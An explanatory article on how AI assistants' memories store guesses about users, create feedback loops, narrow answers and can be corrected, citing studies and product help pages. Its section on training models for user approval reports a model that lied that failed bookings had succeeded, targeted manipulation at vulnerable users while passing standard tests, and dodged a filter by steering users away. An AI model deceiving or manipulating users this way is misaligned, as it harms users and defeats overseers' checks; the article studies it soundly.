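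Models wrongly approved fewer requests when the memory kept tentative wording. With "probably", "may be" or "might be", average wrong approval rates ranged from zero for the Claude models to 13% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. "Reportedly" was the main exception. Four models approved as many requests with it as with a flat statement, and Llama approved nearly as many. Claude Sonnet usually noted in its reasoning that nobody had verified the claim, then approved the request anyway. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, had a wrong approval rate of only 5% across several kinds of hearsay.

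The labels had not solved the problem, but when the agent could also see an official staff directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time, whether or not the memory was correct. Kwon had made the directory reliable, so the result doesn't show what would happen if both sources were wrong.

Most of these models are now old, and a wrong clearance level differs from a wrong preference. Dana can overrule her assistant's guess about hotels, but no official directory lists her tastes. For preferences, the second source is usually Dana herself or her original messages, and the assistant can check with her or reread them before it books anything.

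Ordinary software can also act on the labels, whether or not the model would follow them. Before the model receives any records, software can remove those that are withdrawn or out of scope and block any purchase that depends on an unconfirmed guess. When Dana looks for an anniversary hotel, the software can leave "may prefer cheaper hotels" out of what it gives the model and tell the model to ask about her budget.

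## How remembered guesses can narrow or change what a user wants

When Dana accepts a suggestion, the assistant may save her choice and use it to decide what to suggest next. This can create a feedback loop, in which the assistant treats behaviour it prompted as evidence of her preferences. Her tastes may stay the same while the memory builds up a false picture of them, or the suggestions may change her tastes, which is called preference shaping. Better records can largely fix the false picture, but they can only help to detect a change in her tastes.

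### How a small head start grows

Suppose Dana likes Thai and Lebanese food equally. The assistant's memory contains two Thai orders and one Lebanese order, only because the Thai restaurant was nearer one evening. Each time she asks for a takeaway, the assistant suggests one of the two cuisines with probability proportional to its count. She is equally likely to accept either suggestion, and each acceptance adds 1 to that cuisine's count.

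At first, the assistant suggests Thai food two times out of three. If Dana accepts a Thai suggestion, the counts become 3 and 1, and the chance that the next suggestion is Thai rises to 75%. The chance that her first three accepted suggestions are all Thai is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 40%, and if that happens, the assistant then suggests Thai food 83% of the time. Nothing pushes the counts back towards equality, because Dana is happy with either.

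Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, the share of Thai orders settles down, but at a value that depends on chance. With starting counts of 2 and 1, the probability that it settles below a share *x* is *x*². The average is two thirds, and the possible outcomes vary widely:

| Long-run share of Thai orders | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 25% |
| 50% to 90% | 56% |
| Above 90% | 19% |

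If a thousand people with Dana's tastes used this assistant, about 190 of them would end up eating Thai food more than nine times out of ten. The assistant's memories of them would hold hundreds of real orders, which would look like strong evidence of a preference that none of them has. An assistant that always suggested the cuisine with the higher count would be worse, because it would never offer Lebanese food again.

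### Marking the choices the assistant prompted

The simplest way to break the loop is to learn only from unprompted choices, where the user asked for something without the assistant suggesting it. But this discards a lot of data, and a user who always asks "What should I eat?" would give the assistant nothing to learn from.

The assistant can keep the prompted choices if it also records how often it offered each option. It then counts each accepted suggestion as 1 divided by the probability of making that suggestion. If it suggests Thai food two thirds of the time and Lebanese one third, an accepted Thai suggestion counts as 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 and an accepted Lebanese one as 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3. Thai suggestions are twice as common but count for half as much, so both totals grow at the same average rate, and the extra Thai order at the start matters less and less.

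The corrected totals are noisier, however. Suppose the assistant has made 100 suggestions, 90 of them Thai, and Dana accepts about half of each kind:

| | Thai | Lebanese |
|---|---|---|
| Times offered | 90 | 10 |
| Times accepted, on average | 45 | 5 |
| Total after weighting, on average | 50 | 50 |
| Typical random error in that total | ±5 | ±16 |

The weighting removes the bias, but the Lebanese total depends on only ten offers, and each acceptance adds 10 to it. If the assistant had offered each cuisine 50 times, the typical error would have been ±7 for both. If it offered Lebanese food only one time in ten, it would need 500 suggestions to measure her liking for it equally well. A developer can cap the weight of any one choice, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

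Weighting can't help with an option the assistant never offers, so the assistant should sometimes suggest something its memory doesn't favour. A language model's answer also doesn't include how likely it was to suggest each cuisine, but a developer can estimate this by running the same request several times and counting the answers.

### The same problem in recommender systems

Online platforms create the same kind of loop when they retrain their recommender systems on clicks that earlier recommendations influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user chose items partly for their appeal and partly for their place in the list. An item in second place had to be about 1.7 times as appealing as the first item to be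 chosen over it, and an item in tenth place about 6.3 times as appealing.

The researchers measured how far similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained a recommender once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every step, the overlap kept growing, with no matching benefit to users. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

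An assistant that learns about each user separately would create a feedback loop that pulls each person towards whatever it happened to store about them early on, though it wouldn't necessarily make users more alike. The remedy is similar to the one for recommendation platforms. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could reduce the excess overlap between users and increase the benefit to them. They advise platforms to at least log what they recommended along with what users did. If a memory stores "ordered Thai food" without noting that the assistant had suggested it, the information needed for any correction is missing.

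### How memory narrows an assistant's answers

Memory can narrow what an assistant offers even before a loop begins. Tan and colleagues measured this with MemBubble, a set of 1,000 test cases published in October 2026. In one case, a French-speaking user had asked for help writing about the jazz musician Pat Metheny, who had introduced her to new kinds of music. The test question was which musician should represent a country at a diplomatic event. In ten attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna named four different musicians without memory, and also four when it read the user's full history. With four of the five memory systems tested, it named Metheny all ten times, and with the fifth, nine times.

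All the preferences came from real conversations, in 35 languages. For each one, a model wrote an open-ended question about the same subject in a different situation. The model was given the general category, such as "musician", but not the user's preference. The researchers kept only questions that drew varied answers from a model without memory. They then mixed the conversation containing the preference with up to 50 unrelated ones, to imitate a normal history.

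Six models answered each question ten times, and another model grouped the answers that would be interchangeable for the user. The researchers counted the groups and also calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers were spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*. Ten equivalent answers give an entropy of 0, a split of nine to one gives 0.47, and an even split between two groups gives 1.

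| What the model reads | Different answers in ten, GPT-6-Sol | Different answers in ten, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Average change in entropy, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.67 | 2.30 | – |
| Full history | 3.54 | 2.47 | +2% |
| MemoryOS | 2.81 | 2.11 | −22% |
| NaiveRAG | 2.67 | 2.13 | −23% |
| MemoryBank | 2.41 | 1.93 | −40% |
| A-Mem | 2.28 | 1.79 | −40% |
| Mem0 | 2.16 | 1.98 | −47% |

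Every memory system reduced the variety of every model's answers. On average, entropy was 34.1% lower than with no memory and 34.7% lower than with the full history. The answers also mentioned the stored preference more often where variety fell further. For GPT-5.6-Luna, about 34% of questions got ten equivalent answers with a memory system, compared with 6% without memory.

Tan and colleagues conclude that how systems process memories plays an important part, because giving the model the full history, which contains the same preference, hardly reduced variety. But NaiveRAG still lowered entropy by 23%, even though it retrieves the original conversations without rewriting them. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from selecting the relevant conversation and giving it to the model. The results for Mem0 suggest that rewriting the conversation as a short claim may add to the effect, but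 the systems also retrieve different amounts of text, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Users can't easily undo the narrowing. Telling the model to give each user a novel answer had little effect. Rewording the question in ten ways increased variety, but the models with memory still gave less varied answers than those without. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't close the gap either, and more reasoning tended to reduce variety slightly. Retrieving up to 20 memories instead of a few helped only a little. Longer histories helped more. With 100 unrelated conversations in the history instead of none, the loss of variety with A-Mem fell from 1.39 different answers to 0.54, and with Mem0 it fell from 1.24 to 0.93.

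Labelling preferences as stated or inferred would not have helped the Metheny fan, because she had stated her admiration. The memory needed a scope, such as "music she listens to", and the answering model needed to stay within it. Users also sometimes want narrower answers. If Dana asks for dinner ideas, ten vegetarian dishes are better than five vegetarian dishes and five steaks. MemBubble avoids such questions, though Tan and colleagues accept that people could disagree about whether a preference applies in particular cases.

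The histories in MemBubble are fixed, so the study measures narrowing at one moment. It doesn't show whether variety would keep falling if users accepted the suggestions and the assistant saved their choices.

### When suggestions change the taste itself

If Dana eats Thai food three times a week because the assistant keeps suggesting it, she may come to prefer it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied when this sort of change runs out of control. In their simplest model, a person's interest *μ* in something changes each time they see it:

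*μ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)*μ*ₜ + *b*

The constant *b* is a fixed change in interest at each exposure, and *k* sets how much interest grows or shrinks in proportion to its current level. If *b* is 0 and *k* is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten exposures and keeps growing. If *k* is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 and continues toward zero. Whether repeated suggestions lead to an extreme taste therefore depends on whether exposure makes the person keener or bores them.

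The researchers also simulated a user whose interest rose or fell by a fixed amount depending on whether the user clicked. Five recommenders each chose from 100 items and showed five at a time. With every recommender except a random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. A recommender given the user's exact interests narrowed them faster than two that had to learn them.

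Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were to keep making some random suggestions and adding new options at a steady rate. But a little randomness could backfire by helping the recommender discover the items whose appeal grew fastest. These results follow from assumptions about how interest changes, so they show only what could happen to Dana.

A recommender can do more than cause such changes by accident. If a company trains it to maximise engagement over a long period, it may learn to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict this before a company releases a new recommender:

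1. Train a model on what past users saw and chose, so that it learns how their tastes changed.
2. Use that model to simulate how tastes would change under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with the users' initial tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.
4. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for moving people away from those two baselines.

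Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender at all. The comparison uses this distance:

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here *x*ₜ describes the item the user chose at time *t*, *u*ₜ describes the user's tastes under the new recommender, and *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes their tastes under one of the baselines. Multiplying *x*ₜ by either set of tastes gives the item's appeal to a user with those tastes. The distance is large when the chosen items appeal to the user's tastes under the new recommender but wouldn't appeal to the tastes they would have had under the baseline.

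The researchers tested four recommenders on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The table scores the items each user chose, with higher numbers meaning greater appeal:

| Recommender | Judged by tastes at the time | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
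| Maximises immediate engagement, with the penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measures only engagement would prefer the second recommender, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. Adding the penalty to that recommender reduced engagement by about 30% and made the chosen items far more appealing by both baselines. Adding it to the recommender that maximises immediate engagement improved the items less but didn't reduce engagement.

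A real company can't see users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test of the two long-term recommenders with tastes estimated from past choices. With these estimates, the unpenalised recommender looked better than it was but still ranked below the penalised one. The whole study was a simulation designed to reward changing people's tastes, so it shows that the method can detect such changes but doesn't show that real platforms cause them.

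### Which changes are objectionable

A penalty on all change would also discourage an assistant from helping someone learn. A language tutor or therapy chatbot has to change its users to be useful. And if Dana tries a lentil curry that the assistant suggested and loves it, few people would call that manipulation.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person an AI should serve when the person's preferences can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one will make him a believer who wants more. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. After three, the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

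They compare eight possible goals for an AI and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgement the AI follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| The person's at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind |
| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
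| The person's at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| The person's immediate reaction | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| That of one version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

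A memory that keeps dated statements could lead an assistant to follow a person's initial judgement even after they have changed their mind. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when such a system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, an assistant that treated Dana's statement in March that she was vegetarian as a permanent goal might discourage her from eating fish after she had thought carefully and decided to start. An old statement can help an assistant notice that someone has changed, but the assistant shouldn't try to change them back.

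People need to know how a change in someone's preferences happened to judge whether it was objectionable. Comparing the preferences before and after isn't enough. As the 2024 paper points out, the mathematics of Bob's case could also describe influence that most people would welcome. For example, someone might hate their first piano lesson and later be grateful to the teacher who persuaded them to continue.

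Dana would have good reason to object if the assistant had misled her, hidden options she would have wanted to see, or steered her towards whatever earned its maker the most money. She would have much less reason if it had shown her a fair range of options and explained why it recommended one. Philosophers still disagree about which changes of values are legitimate, so an assistant can't settle the harder cases with a formula. It can at least record what it suggested and what it left out.

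### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers reward a language model for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the Llama model to earn more approval.

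Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. It learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were considering trying something harmful, such as smoking. It also came to agree with even extreme views on political questions.

In another test, only 2% of simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

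Adding safety examples to the training data did little as a safeguard, even when they made up three quarters of the data. A filter that removed harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which would be harder to notice.

No real users took part in the study by Williams and colleagues. They acknowledge that one of their set-ups was unrealistic, because simulated users who chose a harmful action always had a good experience. Still, people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, and the researchers cite a separate study from the same year in which training on feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators.

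The result for the 2% is the most relevant to memory because the model needed information about each user to target its manipulation, and persistent memory could supply that information. Williams and colleagues suggest that users' feedback could even train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile, for example through a memory feature. An inferred record such as "relies heavily on the assistant's advice" could become a cue for manipulation.

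### Evidence that opinions are hard to move

Experiments with real people have found smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. Chaney and Stewart, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the 100-user simulation of repeated retraining.

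In the first three experiments, participants used a website that looked like YouTube. They watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the recommendations were evenly split. Participants answered questions about their opinions a week before watching and again immediately after.

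The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. But they had almost no effect on opinions. The only clear change among liberals and conservatives was in one experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and made some sequences increasingly extreme, but this also had no substantial effect on opinions.

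These results are consistent with a loop that changes people's behaviour but mostly not their tastes. They also suggest that what people choose from a slanted list is a poor guide to what they think. But participants spent an average of only 23 minutes on the website, while an assistant might make suggestions for years. People may also hold views on gun control more firmly than tastes in food or hotels.

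A study of averages could miss the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues found. The smallest average change that the first three experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. If slanted recommendations had moved 2% of people halfway across the scale and no one else, the average change would have been only 0.01. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or from long exposure.

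One study used automated accounts to imitate people with a history of watching extremist videos. When the accounts switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier history. An assistant that stores "interested in conspiracy theories" as a lasting record might not adapt as quickly.

### What separate records can and cannot do

To learn fairly from Dana's choices, the assistant needs to record how each one came about:

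| Field | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Ordered Thai food, 4 June | Ordered Lebanese food, 11 June |
| Who raised it | The assistant | Dana |
| Options the assistant showed | Thai only | None |
| Chance of suggesting that option | 90% | Does not apply |
| Use as evidence of taste | Weighted, or left out | Counted in full |

If the memory also keeps the dates and wording of Dana's earlier statements, a developer can compare them with her recent unprompted choices. Suppose half the takeaways she asked for by name in March were Thai, and 90% were by November. Her taste may have changed, and if the assistant suggested Thai food 200 times in between, those suggestions may be part of the reason. But a good Thai restaurant might have opened nearby. To find out, the developer could have the assistant choose its suggestions at random for some users who agree to take part,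 and compare how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do.

Excluding prompted choices doesn't remove all of the assistant's influence. If months of suggestions have made Dana fond of Thai food, she will start asking for it herself, and the assistant will count those requests as unprompted. They are good evidence of what she wants now, but not of what she would have wanted without the assistant.

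Accurate records also can't stop a model trained on approval or time spent from using them to work out which suggestions will keep Dana coming back. To prevent this, the company has to change what it rewards. It could reward the model for following what users say they want, much as Milli and colleagues used stated preferences to build a Twitter feed, though a system could influence those statements too. The company should also look for harm among the users whose behaviour has changed most, since an average across all users can hide it.

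## How users can inspect and correct the record

Dana is the best judge of whether a guess about her is right, but she can correct it only if she knows about it. Suppose her assistant has stored the crude version of one guess, "prefers cheap hotels", and has since used it in four ways:

- Its profile of her now includes the phrase "favours budget hotels".
- It has made a second guess, "is careful with money", partly because of the first.
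- It has set up a weekly alert for rooms under $120.
- It has drawn up a shortlist of three budget hotels for her anniversary.

### One correction from start to finish

Dana notices the problem when she reads the shortlist, so she should be able to start the correction there. A link under the list opens the record, which shows the claim, a label marking it as a guess, and the three requests it was based on, in her own words. Two of the requests mention her company's limit, so she can see what went wrong.

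She can then do one of four things:

| What Dana does | What she might say | What happens to the record | What happens to the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the guess | "Yes, that's right" | Becomes "inferred but later confirmed" | Stays as it is |
| Edits it | "I look for good value, not the lowest price" | Her sentence replaces it as a stated preference | Includes better hotels with good prices |
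| Limits it | "Only for work trips" | Keeps the claim, with a narrower scope | Loses the price limit |
| Withdraws it | "That was my company's limit, not my taste" | Becomes withdrawn | Loses the price limit |

Dana withdraws the guess. The assistant keeps the records of her three requests, because she did make them, and adds her explanation beside them. It should not conclude that she prefers luxury hotels. That would be another guess, since she has said only that the limit wasn't hers.

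Next, the assistant has to deal with everything it built on the guess. If each record lists what it depends on, and the assistant logs which records it used for each task, ordinary software can do most of the work:

1. Find every item that relied on the withdrawn record.
2. Remove or cancel the items that have no other basis.
3. Work out the others again without the withdrawn record.
4. Repeat the process for anything that relied on the items just changed.

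The alert has no other basis, so the software cancels it. The assistant searches for anniversary hotels again, this time without the price limit. It also rewrites the whole profile from the remaining records, because the old guess may have affected other sentences besides the phrase about hotels.

Suppose the assistant's second guess, that Dana was careful with money, started with a 30% chance of being true. The hotel guess doubled the odds, and a request for discount codes multiplied them by 1.5, raising the chance to 56%. Without the hotel guess, the chance would be 39%. The assistant should lower its confidence in the second guess but keep it, since the request for discount codes still supports it.

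Correcting the memory does not undo every effect of a wrong entry. If the assistant has already booked a non-refundable room because of it, the assistant needs to tell Dana. Anthropic lets people export Claude's memory to other AI services, and a later correction in Claude would presumably not change a copy they had already exported.

Finally, the assistant should tell Dana what it changed: "I've removed the guess about cheap hotels, cancelled the price alert and searched again." She can then check the new shortlist to see whether the correction worked, instead of waiting for the next trip.

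### Why a withdrawn guess needs a marker

If the assistant deletes only "prefers cheap hotels", the three requests remain, and the next time a background process reads them, it may well infer the same preference again. Similarly, OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history.

A marker prevents this by recording that Dana withdrew the guess, and when. Before the assistant saves a new guess, software compares it with the marker. The software has to compare meanings rather than exact words, or a rewording such as "is a budget traveller" would get through. But if the comparison is too loose, it could block a useful note that Dana wants a cheap room near the airport before one early flight.

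The marker should block only guesses. If Dana later says "I'm saving up, so keep it cheap", her statement overrides the marker. If she pays for five more trips herself and asks for cheap rooms each time, the assistant has new evidence and can ask her about it, but it shouldn't restore the old guess on its own.

The drawback is that the assistant has to remember what it must not guess. Companies that send marketing emails have the same problem, since they must keep the addresses of people who unsubscribe to avoid emailing them again. A marker about hotel prices is harmless, but if the assistant had guessed that Dana was pregnant, a note forbidding that guess would keep the subject in the assistant's memory, where someone with access to her account could read it.

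A designer can reduce this cost in several ways, each with a weakness:

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Store a broader rule, such as "make no guesses about health" | Blocks helpful guesses too |
| Let only the filtering software read the marker, not the model that answers | The company still holds the information |
| Store a scrambled code instead of the words | Catches only the exact wording, and anyone who can generate the codes can test likely guesses |
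| Delete the chats behind the guess and keep no marker | New behaviour may bring the guess back |

For a sensitive guess, the assistant should let the user choose between "don't guess this again" and "erase this and keep no note". It should explain that the second option can't stop the assistant from making the same guess again.

### How people react to seeing the guesses

Monteiro and colleagues tested whether showing people what a system has concluded about them alarms them. In the study, 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to the researchers' tool, which makes guesses about users and traces them back to messages. Each participant explored the guesses for about 15 minutes, then rated up to 12. Participants picked half of these themselves, one from each of six categories such as interests and relationships. The tool picked the rest by choosing the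 most sensitive remaining guess in each category. This gave 215 rated guesses.

Participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 and 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average comfort with the guesses was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 gave at least one guess a comfort rating of 2 or less. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal and said the tool had shown patterns they had missed in their own chat logs.

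Surprise made a large difference:

| How participants rated the guess | Number of guesses | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When a guess was both, people tended to object more to how the system could have arrived at it than to its content. This is a reason to show the messages behind a guess along with the guess. Participants used those messages to tell whether the tool had made something up or misunderstood the situation.

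Errors caused much of the discomfort. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 guesses they rated as accurate (9%) and at least 22 of the other 49 (45%). In one case, the tool took a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about them. In another, it recorded an interest in acting because someone had been brainstorming for a course called acting for business.

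Participants also rated 23 of the 166 guesses as correct but not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or feelings. Correcting such a record would make no sense because it is already accurate. Monteiro and colleagues therefore suggest separate controls for correcting or retracting wrong guesses, restricting the use of accurate ones, and letting guesses about passing situations expire.

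People also cared about who would use a guess. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. So when Dana limits a record, she should be able to say who may use it as well as when it applies. She might share her budget with her assistant but not with a hotel's booking agent.

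The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI. They reacted to guesses from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT's own guesses may differ. The selection also favoured striking and sensitive guesses, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary guesses are wrong or unwelcome.

### Earlier profiles that people could open

The idea of letting people inspect a system's model of them is decades old. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, called such a model a scrutable user model. *The um Toolkit for Cooperative User Modelling* (Kay, 1995) described software that stored each piece of evidence about a user with its source, and distinguished what users had told it from what programs had observed or inferred. The software weighed the evidence only when a program needed to know something about the user, and users could look at the evidence and add their own. This is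 close to a labelled memory that draws its conclusions afresh from the original material.

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) tested a news recommender whose users could see and change the keywords that represented their interests. People liked this control, but their edits could make the recommendations worse. An assistant can reduce that risk by showing the effect of an edit straight away. If Dana changes her record to "likes luxury hotels" and sees no hotels under $600, she can choose a milder wording.

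A control can also look effective and do little. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Depending on which group a volunteer was in, pressing it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, or none at all. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos to each group:

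| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that it doesn't intend these controls to remove whole topics, because that could trap people in echo chambers. But someone who presses "Not interested" can't tell how little will change. The most effective button gave YouTube an exact instruction about one channel, while "Not interested" left it to work out what the person disliked. An assistant has the same problem if Dana says only "no" to a shortlist of hotels, so it should ask whether she objects to the price, the area or the hotels themselves.

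Many people don't know about such controls. The Pew Research Center (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, directed 963 American Facebook users to a page listing the interests and traits that Facebook had assigned to them for advertising. Of these users, 74% had not known that the list existed, and 27% said it didn't describe them accurately.

The help pages for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot don't say how many people open or edit their memories. If the Facebook result is any guide, a page in the settings won't reach many of the people who need it. Dana would see a link beside an answer affected by a guess when she has a reason to care.

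### What four assistants let users do

Users of all four assistants can see some of what the assistant remembers and delete it, but deleting a chat has different effects:

| Assistant | What users can see and change | Whether answers show their sources | What deleting a chat leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary they can correct, or a list of saved memories in the older version | Yes, though some may be missing | Any separate saved memory that came from the chat |
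| Claude | A list of topics they can edit or delete | Links to past chats it refers to | Memory entries that came from the chat |
| Gemini | A summary they can edit | Labels for past chats and saved information, which are sometimes wrong | Nothing that Gemini uses to personalise answers, but a copy may remain if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Copilot | Saved memories they can delete | The help pages don't mention this | Saved memories that came from the chat, in the Microsoft 365 version |

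ChatGPT has the widest range of controls. When it shows its sources, a user can open them and sometimes mark one as not relevant. OpenAI says users can also tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when, which limits the use of a record without removing it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place.

Removing something from ChatGPT completely can take several steps. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

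In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic promises that users can see everything Claude remembers. Claude's older memory removed deleted chats from its summary, usually within a day, but Anthropic says that in the current version, memory entries from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them separately. Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religion unless the user turns that option on, which avoids some of the most awkward corrections.

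According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers. But if a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Previous chats" label under answers that draw on old conversations, and warns that the label may be wrong.

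Information from connected apps takes more work to remove. In guidance from early 2026, Google told users to disconnect the app and also delete the chats that mentioned the information. If they did only one, Gemini could still find the information in the remaining chats or the connected app.

Microsoft says Copilot users can delete saved memories one at a time or all at once, but that turning off the memory feature doesn't delete them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Microsoft's office software, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it either. Users have to manage those memories through a separate Microsoft setting.

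If Dana used Claude and deleted the three hotel chats, an entry saying that she prefers cheap hotels would remain. If she deleted the entry but kept the chats, Claude could still search them on a paid plan unless she turned search off. In Gemini, deleting the chats would remove the guess, but she would also lose her travel plans. The help pages for these products don't describe a label that separates guesses from statements or a marker that stops a guess from returning.

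### Whether a correction reaches the answer

Users can also correct an assistant by talking to it, but the assistant may agree and leave its notes unchanged. Mao and colleagues, who measured how often agents save users' questionable claims, tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. In some runs, the user took the claim back in conversation. In others, the user asked the agent to correct or delete its note, or told it to treat every note as unverified. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim after two such messages:

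| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Taking the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asking the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to edit its note worked about twice as well as taking the claim back. The improvement looks small partly because the agents had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs. Across all subjects, Hermes-Agent's failure rate was 35.3% with no remedy and 30.0% in runs where it had saved nothing. Cleaning up every note perfectly might therefore have lowered the failure rate by about 5 points, which is about as much as asking for an edit did.

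Yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. Mao and colleagues don't establish why the answers improved anyway. The agents may have written a correction beside the claim instead of removing it, or the user's messages may have made them generally more cautious. The second explanation would fit the results for OpenClaw, whose failure rate fell slightly below the rate for runs with no saved claim.

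If Dana asks her assistant to delete "prefers cheap hotels" and it replies "Done", she has reason to check that the note is gone. It would be safer for software to make the change and show her the updated record. Telling the model to distrust every note had the lowest failure rates, but the study didn't measure how this affects correct notes.

Preventing the note worked about as well as editing it later. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced Hermes-Agent's save rate from 22.8% to 14.2% and its failure rate to 29.3%. A weak warning lowered the failure rate only to 33.6%. But to give such an instruction, a user must know in advance what the agent shouldn't save, and Dana didn't know her assistant would guess about hotels.

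Copies cause a further problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested what remains after a user asks a system to forget something. They hid random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in conversations and had a model write summaries of the key facts. After deleting the codes in various ways, they asked the agent for them directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and tried to trick it into revealing its memory. The table shows how often a code came back in the test of 50 cases:

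| What the system deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original message only | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the original message and the summary | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original had no detectable effect in the test. The figure was as low as 20% because most summaries had left out the code. When the system kept no summaries, deleting the original cut the rate from 79% to zero with Gemma and from 70% to zero with GPT-4o mini.

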